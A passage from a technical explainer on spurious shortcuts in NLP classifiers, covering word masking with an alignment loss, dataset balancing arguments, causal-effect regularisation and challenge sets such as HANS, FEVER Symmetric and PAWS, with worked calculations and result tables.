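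The comparison with "!!" matters because removing hundreds of directions from a vector with 1,024 components might do damage regardless of what they encoded. The experiment is still only indirect evidence about masking, because projection makes the feature unavailable at test time, whereas DBR leaves all words visible then. Word overlap is also a relation between two sentences rather than a word.

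Joshi and colleagues also tested whether balancing the labels is enough to keep a feature from affecting a model's predictions. They trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high overlap, where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, and tested it on pairs with less than 20% overlap. All three labels were equally common in both groups. The model did poorly on the low-overlap pairs, especially the entailments. A similar test with "!!" showed little difference between the groups.

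The likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. A model needs to know that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms to see that "It stayed cold for the whole week" implies "It stayed cold for the entire week", but it needs to know that northern Canada is cold to see that someone who lives there stays in a cold place. When a feature is needed, the two groups require different reasoning, so there is no reason to expect a model to perform equally well on both.

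These results also change how we should read attempts to erase shortcuts from representations. Joshi and colleagues, like Lyu and colleagues, found that some older remedies made negation easier to detect. Joshi and colleagues also found this for word overlap, but "!!" usually became harder to detect. They measured compression, which is how much the model's vectors shorten a record of which texts have the feature. Higher compression means easier detection.

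| Training | "!!" | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

A model that understands "not good" has to encode "not" somewhere, which means a probe can find it. So if a probe easily detects a word that the meaning depends on, that is weak evidence of a shortcut, and making the word undetectable doesn't necessarily improve the model.

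### What a needed word costs in the alignment loss

When the hidden word is needed for the meaning, DBR's alignment loss sets a low limit on how confident the model should be on the full input.

Suppose that the masked copy contains no information about the label and that the model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3 on it. Let $q$ be the probability of the correct label on the full input. By symmetry, the other two labels share the rest equally, with $r = (1-q)/2$ each. The loss is then

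$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\log q + \lambda\,\text{JSD}\big((q, r, r),\ (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)\big).$$

The cross-entropy falls as $q$ rises, and above 1/3 the divergence grows. The derivative of the divergence is half the logarithm of the fraction below, so the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{1}{q} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\log\frac{q\,(r + \tfrac13)}{r\,(q + \tfrac13)}.$$

At $\lambda = 1.5$ the solution is $q \approx 0.875$. To check, take $r = 0.0625$. The fraction is 4.59 and its logarithm is 1.523, so the right side is $0.75 \times 1.523 = 1.142$. The left side is $1/0.875 = 1.143$.

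If the needed word is hidden only half the time, the penalty is zero the other half of the time, as long as no other hidden word matters. This halves the average penalty, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

| λ | Best probability, word always hidden | Best probability, word hidden half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.875 |

Without the penalty, the best probability would be 1. The correct label is still the most probable in every case, so the ceiling alone doesn't produce wrong answers. But a network can't set its confidence for each text separately. If it learns to give "not" less weight in general, it may mislabel some pairs in which the other evidence favors the wrong label.

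The assumption of equal thirds is exact if three words are equally common in the gap and each leads to a different label. The same masked text then appears with three different labels, and the model's total loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability of one third.

Real data are less balanced. Suppose most texts with this gap are contradictions, and the model's prediction on the masked copy is 75% contradiction and 12.5% for each of the other labels. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the same calculation, now letting the two wrong labels take unequal shares, gives a best probability of about 0.96 when the correct label is contradiction but only 0.82 when it is entailment. The penalty therefore lowers the best probability most for negated entailments, the pairs the method should help.

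### Whether a single word may predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a position that seems to support hiding any predictive word. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In a properly constructed dataset, each label would be equally likely given any one word:

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \quad \text{for every word } x_i \text{ and label } y,$$

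where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is "amazing". They accept that the word occurs more often in positive film reviews, and that a system built only to classify such reviews would benefit from using it. But negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how people write reviews and reveals very little about whether a machine understands them.

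They also explain why such correlations are hard to avoid. If two labels are equally common and a writer discards a fraction $r$ of the texts in which a word appears with the "wrong" label, the word appears with the other label in a share $1/(2-r)$ of its remaining occurrences. At $r = 0.5$, that share is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

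Gardner and colleagues tested whether each of the 28,000 words in SNLI appears disproportionately with one label. By their criterion, a word that occurs 100 times is suspicious if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. The words most strongly tied to the neutral label were "for" and "to".

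Models do pick up some of these weak associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single words on their own to a version of ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 most strongly associated words with the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, a single word is a very unnatural input, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

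Gardner and colleagues' formal condition requires only that a word predict nothing *on its own*; the combination of words can still determine the label completely. Joshi and colleagues read them as rejecting any reliance on a single word, but a model can satisfy the condition and still change its answer every time someone adds "not". An alignment loss penalises this change, so the condition doesn't justify using one on needed words.

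Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows how far apart the two requirements are. He constructs a small grammar for sentences made of a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective. These four sentences illustrate one of its settings:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious | positive |
| The pizza isn't disappointing | positive |
| The pizza is disappointing | negative |
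| The pizza isn't delicious | negative |

If all four sentences are equally common, every word occurs equally often with both labels. The dataset then meets Gardner and colleagues' condition, and local mutual information is zero for every word. Yet changing "isn't" to "is" always reverses the sentiment. A selector based on counts would not select "isn't", but an attribution method probably would, because a model has to use that word to classify these sentences correctly.

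Conversely, a word can predict the label without affecting it. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the sentiment of any sentence. Eisenstein thinks efforts to remove artefacts should concentrate on words like this.

He also argues that a dataset in which no word is informative would be extremely rare. His toy grammar already needs three balances, and a larger one would need many more. Identifying the harmful correlations therefore takes knowledge of the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who the actors are. Neither requirement explains why researchers worry about "isn't" and not about "delicious", since both words change the label and can be informative, so treating negation as the special problem needs a further argument.

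In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubt that removing correlations between single words and labels would be enough. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the four pairs. It then mislabels "not very good" because it has learned to label "very good" positive. Balancing every longer combination of words as well would leave nothing to learn from.

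Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some of the correlations as useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation can reasonably assume that the recipient is happy. Schwartz and Stanovsky call such defaults fallback meanings and consider the ability to use them central to understanding language. Training a model to ignore "gift" would remove this default. Because a default can be wrong in a particular context, they also suggest that models should sometimes abstain or ask for clarification.

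### Why removing an irrelevant feature can also hurt

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that removing a feature can raise the error even when the feature adds no information about the answer. Its smallest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which fully determine the target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number, adds no information beyond $z_1$ and $z_2$.

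The only training example is $z = (1, 0)$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it, and the proof assumes that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.

| Model | Weight on $z_1$ | Weight on $z_2$ | Weight on $s$ | Sum of squares | Prediction for $z = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without $s$ | 2 | 0 | none | 4 | 0 |
| With $s$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $\alpha$ |

The correct answer for $z = (0, 1)$ is 2. If $\alpha = 1.5$, the model with the spurious feature predicts 1.5 and the model without it predicts 0, so removing $s$ increases the error. If $\alpha = -1$, the model with $s$ predicts −1, so removing $s$ reduces the error. Removal increases the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. The training data contain no information about $z_2$, and the spurious feature happens to provide a good or a bad guess about it.

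The general theorem covers noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features and the same preference for small weights. Whether removal helps depends on how the core features are distributed in training and testing. Balancing the data so that $s$ and $y$ are independent doesn't guarantee an improvement. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another, in one example from 2/3 to 1. Similarly, masking "no" could make a model depend more on "never".

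BERT has far more parameters than MNLI has examples, but it isn't a linear model, MNLI's labels contain errors, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights rather than zero. The proof therefore shows that removal can do harm, but not that it will in a language model. In image experiments, Khani and Liang found that the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, because more data left fewer features unseen.

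They also tested the idea on toxic comments, using logistic regression and only 500 labelled examples. Replacing 17 identity terms with a single token lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic comments containing it rose by 19. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from matching questionable labels, since annotators had labelled the phrase "username is gay" as toxic.

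By another measure, removing the identity terms helped a great deal. Khani and Liang counted a comment as correct only if the model's answer stayed correct under every possible change to those terms. The model with the terms scored 74.9%, while the model without them stayed at 89.0% because changing the terms doesn't change its input.

Khani and Liang propose a way to recover the lost accuracy without collecting more labels. The model with the spurious feature labels a large set of unlabelled texts, and a new model without the feature trains on both these labels and the original ones. They prove that in the linear setting, the two models make the same predictions. On the toxic comments, the method recovered about half of the drop, bringing accuracy to 89.6%.

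### Training towards a word's estimated effect

Li and colleagues introduced soft masking partly to protect needed words. Hiding a needed word half the time raises the confidence ceiling from 0.875 to 0.967 in the calculation above, but soft masking may still hide "not" nearly every time. Excluding words that rank highly for two labels doesn't protect "not" either, because "not" is strongly associated with only one label, contradiction.

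In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) propose estimating how much a word really affects the label and training the model to give it that much influence. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead a model if the rest of the review is negative but helps show what the reviewer thought if the text is ambiguous.

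They define a word's effect as the average change in the correct label when the word is added and the rest of the text stays the same:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g_0(X_i, 1) - g_0(X_i, 0)\big].$$

Here $X_i$ is the text apart from the word, 1 and 0 stand for present and absent, and $g_0$ is an ideal model that always knows the correct label. An ordinary classifier $g$ could take its place, but it may have learned to overrate the word, and the estimate would then be too high. Bansal and Sharma correct this with a second term:

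$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(X_i, 1) - g(X_i, 0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(X_i, T_i)\,\big(Y_i - g(X_i, T_i)\big),$$

where $T_i$ records whether the word is present and $Y_i$ is the label. The function $\alpha$, which a neural network learns, gives large weights to texts where the word is surprising. For example, comments that contained "kill" among other violent language got weights below 2, while comments with "kill" in a less violent context got weights above 6. The latter reveal more about the word itself, because the rest of the text doesn't already suggest toxicity.

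The estimate can then serve as the target of a penalty on the classifier $f$:

$$\lambda\,\big(f(X, 1) - f(X, 0) - \hat\tau\big)^2.$$

With $\hat\tau = 0$, this has the same goal as an alignment loss. In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma used a version that is easier to train. They added copies of the texts with the word inserted or removed, and changed the copies' labels more often when the estimated effect was larger.

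To check the estimates, the researchers planted words with known effects in online comments. In one test, the true effect was 0.50 and the word was closely tied to the rest of the text. The simple estimate from an ordinary BERT classifier was off by 0.20, and the corrected estimate was off by 0.01. In film reviews, where nobody knows the true effect, the correction reduced the estimated effect of a high rating from 0.72 to 0.53.

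The classification results are more mixed. Bansal and Sharma divided the test texts into four groups by label and whether the word was present. They reported both overall accuracy and the average across the groups, which gives more weight to texts that break the usual pattern. These are the percentages for BERT.

| Training | Film ratings, overall | Film ratings, group average | "Kill", overall | "Kill", group average |
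|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 56.3 | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| Word removed from the input | 78.7 | 76.8 | 78.4 | 66.0 |
| Towards an effect of zero | 89.3 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| Towards the estimated effect | 89.4 | 63.4 | 79.7 | 66.3 |

For "kill", training towards the estimated effect did slightly better than the other three methods on both measures. For film ratings, it kept overall accuracy high, but training towards zero did too, with a better group average. Removing the rating gave by far the best group average but lowered overall accuracy by about ten points. The difference is largest in negative reviews that contain a high rating. Ordinary BERT classified 5.8% of them correctly, compared with 15.3% after training towards the estimate and 79.4% with the rating removed. The better method therefore depends on how common such reviews will be in use.

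Overall accuracy is measured on data in which the shortcut mostly works, so it favours letting the word influence predictions. A team that expects the correlation to change after deployment should give the group average more weight.

### What observed text can't reveal about an effect

Estimating a word's effect requires overlap, meaning that similar texts must sometimes contain the word and sometimes lack it. If "kill" occurred only in violent comments, no method could separate its effect from that of the violence. At the lowest overlap Bansal and Sharma tested, the corrected estimate for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was off by 0.16 when the true effect was 0.30.

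The estimate also reproduces the prejudices of the people who labelled the data. "Gay" had an estimated effect of 0.22 on toxicity and "black" 0.13, while "guys" was close to zero. Bansal and Sharma take the first two values as possible signs of annotator bias. Someone then has to decide that the target effect should be zero, even though the estimate from the data is higher.

Effects in opposite directions also cancel when averaged. In the four pizza sentences, adding negation turns a positive sentence negative as often as it turns a negative one positive, so the average effect is zero even though negation matters in every sentence. Training towards this estimate would teach a model to ignore negation, just as an alignment loss would. The probability of necessity avoids this problem because it counts changes in either direction.

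*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) studies when the data determine an attribute's effect on the label. One sufficient condition is that the labels depend only on the text and researchers can generate versions of the text with the attribute changed. Datasets in which annotators label finished reviews meet the first part of this condition fairly well. MNLI meets it less well because its writers knew the intended label before they wrote the hypothesis.

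Kumar and colleagues also prove that rough estimates can be good enough, as long as they rank the attributes correctly. In a simplified linear model, they penalise the weight on each attribute in proportion to $1/|\hat\tau|$. Suppose a relevant attribute has a true effect of 0.4 and an irrelevant one has none, but the estimates are 0.2 and 0.1. The penalties are then 5 and 10, so training still favours the relevant attribute. The proof assumes that the model's representation already separates the attributes cleanly, which is a strong assumption for BERT.

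### Deciding whether to hide a given word

The probability of necessity suggests a short test that needs only a few dozen texts and a human reader:

1. Draw about 60 training texts in which the method would hide the word, covering all the labels with which it occurs.
2. Replace the word in each text with another that fits the grammar but has a different meaning. For "not", "also" would do, but "never" would not.
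3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original labels to label the new texts, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer.
4. If the label never changes, hide the word wherever the method selects it. With 60 texts and no changes, the true rate of change is probably below 5%.
5. If the label often changes, leave the word visible. Adding examples in which the word appears with other labels can weaken the shortcut without hiding the word. These should include the constructions that models find difficult, such as double negation.
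6. If the label changes only in certain kinds of text, hide the word only in the others.

"Spielberg" should pass at step 4, except in the occasional review that compares a film with one of Spielberg's. "Not" will almost certainly fail at step 5. "Excellent" and "8/10" belong under step 6, because a long review usually makes its verdict clear without them but a short one may not.

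## Testing whether the model still relies on the words

A model that no longer relies on shortcut words should do better on texts where those words point to the wrong label. Li and colleagues tested DBR on four challenge sets: HANS and MNLI-hard for models trained on MNLI, FEVER Symmetric for FEVER, and PAWS for QQP. Only MNLI-hard and FEVER Symmetric test whether a model relies on single words, while HANS and PAWS test whether it relies on word overlap, which masking words doesn't directly target.

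### What each challenge set breaks

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains pairs like the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", which uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Some hypotheses rearrange the premise's words, some copy consecutive words ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"), and some copy a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). Half of the hypotheses do follow from their premises, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. On a sample of the pairs, three linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers averaged 76%.

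MNLI-hard is the part of MNLI that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only fastText model got wrong, a little under half of the test set. In one MNLI pair of the kind that belongs there, the premise describes a chest "full to overflowing" with garments, and the hypothesis is "The chest wasn't big enough to completely contain all of the garments". The label is entailment, although the negation suggests a contradiction. One of the stronger models of 2018 scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

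FEVER Symmetric removes the link between a claim's words and its label. In FEVER's training claims, "did not" goes with "refutes" 83% of the time. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, took 239 pairs of claim and evidence, wrote a second pair with the same label but the opposite facts, and then crossed the two:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
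| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | He was their point guard for 13 seasons | refutes |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | The Giants were his only team | refutes |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | The Giants were his only team | supports |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | He was their point guard for 13 seasons | supports |

Each claim now occurs once with each label, so the claim alone doesn't predict the label. BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with these two labels and 58.3% on the new pairs.

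PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests whether a model relies on word overlap to judge question pairs. An example would be "Is Spanish harder than French?" and "Is French harder than Spanish?", which share all their words but are not duplicates. According to Utama and colleagues, models trained on QQP do worse than random guessing on PAWS.

The correct answers in HANS depend on word order and clause structure, so a method could remove the negation shortcut completely and gain nothing on HANS. If a masking method does gain on it, something else should explain the gain. One possible explanation involves the MNLI training set, in which McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". An ordinary model can learn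 to associate these exceptions with the negation and keep the overlap shortcut. Hiding the negation prevents this, which might weaken the overlap shortcut. But 133 pairs are very few among 392,702, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Why one score can mislead

The total score on HANS combines accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, which can be very different. In the tests of Joshi and colleagues, BERT-base got 99.2% of the entailed pairs right but only 12.9% of the others, for an average of 56%. If BERT already gives the non-entailed pairs a slightly lower probability of entailment, making it answer "entailment" less often will raise the total, even if it has learned nothing new about word order. A simple control is to raise the ordinary model's threshold for answering "entailment" and see how much of the gain this reproduces. PAWS has the same problem because most of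 its pairs are non-duplicates, so a model that always answers "not a duplicate" scores well. Utama and colleagues therefore report the two classes separately.

The scoring rule can also matter. HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so McCoy and colleagues take the model's most probable label and count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. An alternative is to add the probabilities of those two labels. The choice made little difference for their models, which nearly always gave one label more than 50%, but DBR makes models less confident. Suppose a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. The first rule counts this as entailment, while the second counts it as non-entailment, with a combined probability of 0.60. Both results are worth reporting for models trained with an alignment loss.

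HANS may also exaggerate how much a model relies on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
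| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on word overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs like "probably". A model may fail on these because it hasn't learned what they imply, rather than because it relies on overlap.

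The MNLI figure could make the model look less reliant on word overlap than it is, though. About half of the exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted in the training set contain a negation in the premise. If the development set is similar, a model can get many high-overlap pairs right by using a negation shortcut. The true extent of the overlap problem probably lies between the two figures.

### Differences between training runs

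Training the same model twice can give very different results on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, rearranged words, not entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 |
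| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |

The rearranged, non-entailed pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so the 50-point difference between the best and worst runs on these pairs changes the total score by about 8 points. That is enough to make a useless method look effective in a comparison that uses only one run per method. Li and colleagues gained 0.3 points on HANS when they stopped masking words like "the", which is far too small a gain to distinguish from this variation between runs.

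Averaging over several runs helps, but even five runs of each method can be too few. The standard deviation on the rearranged pairs was 12 points, so with five runs each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $12\sqrt{2/5}$, or 7.6 points. A gain of 10 points on these pairs could therefore easily be chance.

The average can also hide a split between two kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research on the same 100 models, which found that the models that did well on the rearranged pairs occupy a separate region of the space of possible weights from those that failed. This suggests that chance events in training push a model towards one strategy or the other. Reporting every run is therefore useful, since a method might work by making the better strategy more common.

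### Testing the words directly

Challenge sets test shortcuts that other people chose. A team that has masked its own list of words can test those words directly. The right test depends on whether a word is irrelevant to the task or needed for it.

To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant word, one can swap the word for another and count how often the prediction changes. A review should get the same label whether it mentions Spielberg or another director. It's better to use several replacement names, because one of them may be a shortcut word too, and to compare the result with an ordinary model's. Replacing the name with the MASK token would be a poor test of DBR, which trains the model to give the same answer whether the name is present or masked. A low rate of change would show that the model learned to do this, but not that it treats different names alike.

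A needed word calls for the opposite approach. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the prediction should often change if "not" disappears, so the test has to keep the word and change the context. Here is a small set of this kind:

| Premise | "The museum is not open on Mondays" | "The museum is open on Mondays" |
|---|---|---|
| The museum closes every Monday | entailment | contradiction |
| The museum opens every day of the week | contradiction | entailment |
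| The museum has a large garden | neutral | neutral |

If a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it answers "contradiction" for the whole middle column and gets one of three right. A model that ignores "not" gives the same answers in both columns, so it can be right in both for at most one premise. Ignoring "not" is the main danger of applying an alignment loss to a word the model needs, and neither HANS nor PAWS is designed to detect it.

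Changing the context can introduce new difficulties, which Joshi and colleagues consider a general weakness of such tests. In this example, the model has to infer that a museum that closes on Mondays isn't open then. The right-hand column is a control. If the model mislabels the pair without "not", we can learn little about negation from its mistake on the pair with "not".

Generating hundreds of these sets with a language model would save work, but the generated text may contain shortcuts of its own. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that read only the hypothesis reached high accuracy on inference data written by language models. Using each hypothesis with all three labels prevents this. The premises could still reveal the labels, though, so it would be sensible to check whether a classifier can predict them from the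 premises alone.

### Comparing groups of examples

Researchers can also get evidence from the existing development set by dividing it by label and by whether the word is present, then comparing the groups before and after the new training. For negation in MNLI, the most useful comparison is between entailed pairs with a negation word and entailed pairs without one. For BERT-base, Meissner and colleagues instead compared the entailed pairs with a negation word to the whole set, which mixes the effect of the word with differences in difficulty between labels.

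If a word is irrelevant, the model should end up about equally accurate on sentences with and without it. A gap may remain for a needed word because the two groups can require different knowledge, so the change in the gap is then more informative than its size. Small groups also make the comparison noisy, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 200 pairs has a standard error of 2.8 points.

*HypoNLI* (2020) measures a similar gap, the difference in accuracy between easy and hard examples. Easy examples have a pattern in the hypothesis that usually goes with the correct label, while in hard examples the pattern suggests a wrong one. The gap shows how far a model relies on these patterns, but it can also shrink because the model does worse on easy examples. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on easy examples and stays at 70% on hard ones, the gap halves even though the model has only got worse.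 The two accuracies should therefore always appear alongside the gap.

A model can also learn the shortcut in reverse, treating "no" as evidence *against* a contradiction. Such a model would do well on MNLI-hard, which excludes most contradictions that contain "no" because the fastText model classified them correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary contradictions with "no" would fall, so it's a good idea to test on those as well as on MNLI-hard.

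### Reliance that moves to other shortcuts

Removing one shortcut can make a model depend more on another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this with six artificial tasks, each with two planted shortcuts. The first was a particular word or number that appeared with a label, and the second was a match between the two inputs, such as the same opening phrase. They trained BERT with three older debiasing methods (example reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation) aimed only at the first shortcut.

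They measured reliance as the share of predictions that agree with a shortcut, in data where the shortcut has no connection with the correct label. With two labels, 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance. These are four of the results for example reweighting, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Other shortcut | Accuracy with neither shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
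| Compare the sums of the first five numbers | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Resolve a pronoun using common sense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

The model stopped relying on the targeted shortcut every time, so testing it only on a challenge set for that shortcut would make the method look successful. But the model mostly switched to the other shortcut, and its accuracy without shortcuts hardly improved. Ravichander and colleagues write that reliance on the second shortcut consistently increased. Their figures support this for product of experts and example reweighting, where reliance rose in all six tasks, but with confidence regularisation it fell in three of the six.

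Ravichander and colleagues also asked whether removing the only shortcut in a dataset helps a model learn the task. Accuracy at comparing two numbers rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with example reweighting, but accuracy on the pronoun task stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that these remedies can work when the model is able to learn the task but takes a shortcut instead, and that they can't make a task learnable. Even this may be optimistic, because BERT already did fairly well on three of the other tasks and none of the remedies improved it there. It is useful to measure an ordinary model's accuracy on examples without the shortcut beforehand, because masking is unlikely to help if that accuracy is close to guessing.

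They did not test word masking, but DBR could well have the same problem. It chooses words using the attribution scores of an ordinary model, and a shortcut that this model hardly uses won't score highly. Once the strongest shortcut is gone, the finished model may rely on a weaker one that was never chosen. One way to check is to recompute the attribution scores on the finished model and apply the tests above to the words that now score highest.

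Li and colleagues examined attribution scores after training, but they show only one example, the pair in which the ordinary model relied mainly on "sweeney" and got the label wrong. The DBR model spread its attribution over more words and got the label right, which they take as evidence that it now understands the text better. But "we are flying low" occurs in both sentences, and the correct label appears to be entailment, so a model that had switched to relying on word overlap would probably show the same pattern.

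Planting two artificial shortcuts would be a stronger test. A team could mask only the first and measure the model's reliance on both, as Ravichander and colleagues did.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

Another approach is to train a probe to detect the shortcut from the model's internal vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov reported in 2021 that models trained with remedies for shortcuts can encode those shortcuts more accessibly than ordinary models. Lyu and colleagues found the same for word overlap in MNLI, using BERT-base:

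| Training | Probe accuracy for overlap | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 61.2% |
| Example reweighting | 90.4% | 66.2% |
| Product of experts | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 93.3% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive training (DCT) | 85.4% | 68.3% |

All four methods improved performance on HANS, although three made overlap easier for a probe to detect and one made it harder. How easily a probe finds a shortcut is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves. One reason, according to Ravichander and colleagues, is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use for its predictions.

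Joshi and colleagues also support their reply, that a model has to encode a feature it needs, with an artificial task in which a small network reads ten numbers. In one version, the label depends only on whether the first two numbers match, and a 2 anywhere in the list is irrelevant. In the other, a 2 anywhere in the list reverses the label. They varied how strongly the 2 correlated with the label in the training data. As the correlation weakened, an irrelevant 2 became harder to detect in the network's vectors, but a needed 2 remained easy to detect even with no correlation, because the network had to combine it with the other numbers.

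This explains why a needed feature stays detectable, but not why some remedies make it *more* detectable, or how DCT could make overlap harder to detect and still do best on HANS. For now, probing seems most useful for irrelevant words such as directors' names, which a model doesn't need to encode once it stops using them.

### Symptoms and what to do about them

The table gives the most likely causes of some common test results, though several can occur together.

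| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is lower on nearly all texts | λ is too high, or the masking hides needed words | Check accuracy on the masked copies; if it hasn't risen, lower λ or leave the needed words visible |
| HANS improves but MNLI-hard doesn't | A lucky run, or a general reluctance to answer "entailment" | Train at least five times, report each label separately, and compare with an ordinary model whose threshold has been raised |
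| MNLI-hard improves but HANS doesn't | The method removed word shortcuts but not overlap | Add training pairs with high overlap and no entailment, then test on constructions that those pairs don't contain |
| In-distribution accuracy falls only where the shortcut gives the right answer | The model has lost the benefit of the shortcut | Accept the loss if the shortcut won't hold in use; otherwise lower λ |
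| In-distribution accuracy falls on other examples too | The masking removes too much of the text | Hide fewer words, or hide them less often |
| Negated entailments improve, but negated contradictions get worse | The model ignores "not" or has learned the shortcut in reverse | Keep "not" visible and add examples in which it occurs with other labels |
| Swapping an irrelevant word still changes predictions | The method rarely selects the word, or the model treats it like similar words that it doesn't mask | Mask the whole category, such as all directors' names |
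| The targeted shortcut is gone, but accuracy without shortcuts hasn't improved | The model has moved to another shortcut, or can't learn the task | Repeat the word selection on the new model; if accuracy is still near guessing, use a stronger model or better data |

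## What the published experiments found

DBR raises BERT's accuracy on every challenge set that Li and colleagues tried, with almost no loss on ordinary test data. It is less clear that hiding shortcut words causes the improvement, because in the MASKER experiments, hiding random words produced much of the gain that hiding shortcut words did.

### DBR compared with plain BERT

Li and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI, FEVER and QQP, with ordinary fine-tuning and with the two versions of DBR. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

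| Test | Ordinary | Hard masking | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER, in-distribution | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER Symmetric 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP, in-distribution | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

The models still rely heavily on shortcuts after this training. With soft masking, the model labels fewer than half of the PAWS pairs correctly, although there are only two possible labels. It scores 59.2% on Symmetric 1, where random guessing between the two labels would give 50%. The gap between the ordinary MNLI score and the MNLI-hard score shrinks from 7.5 points to 5.7.

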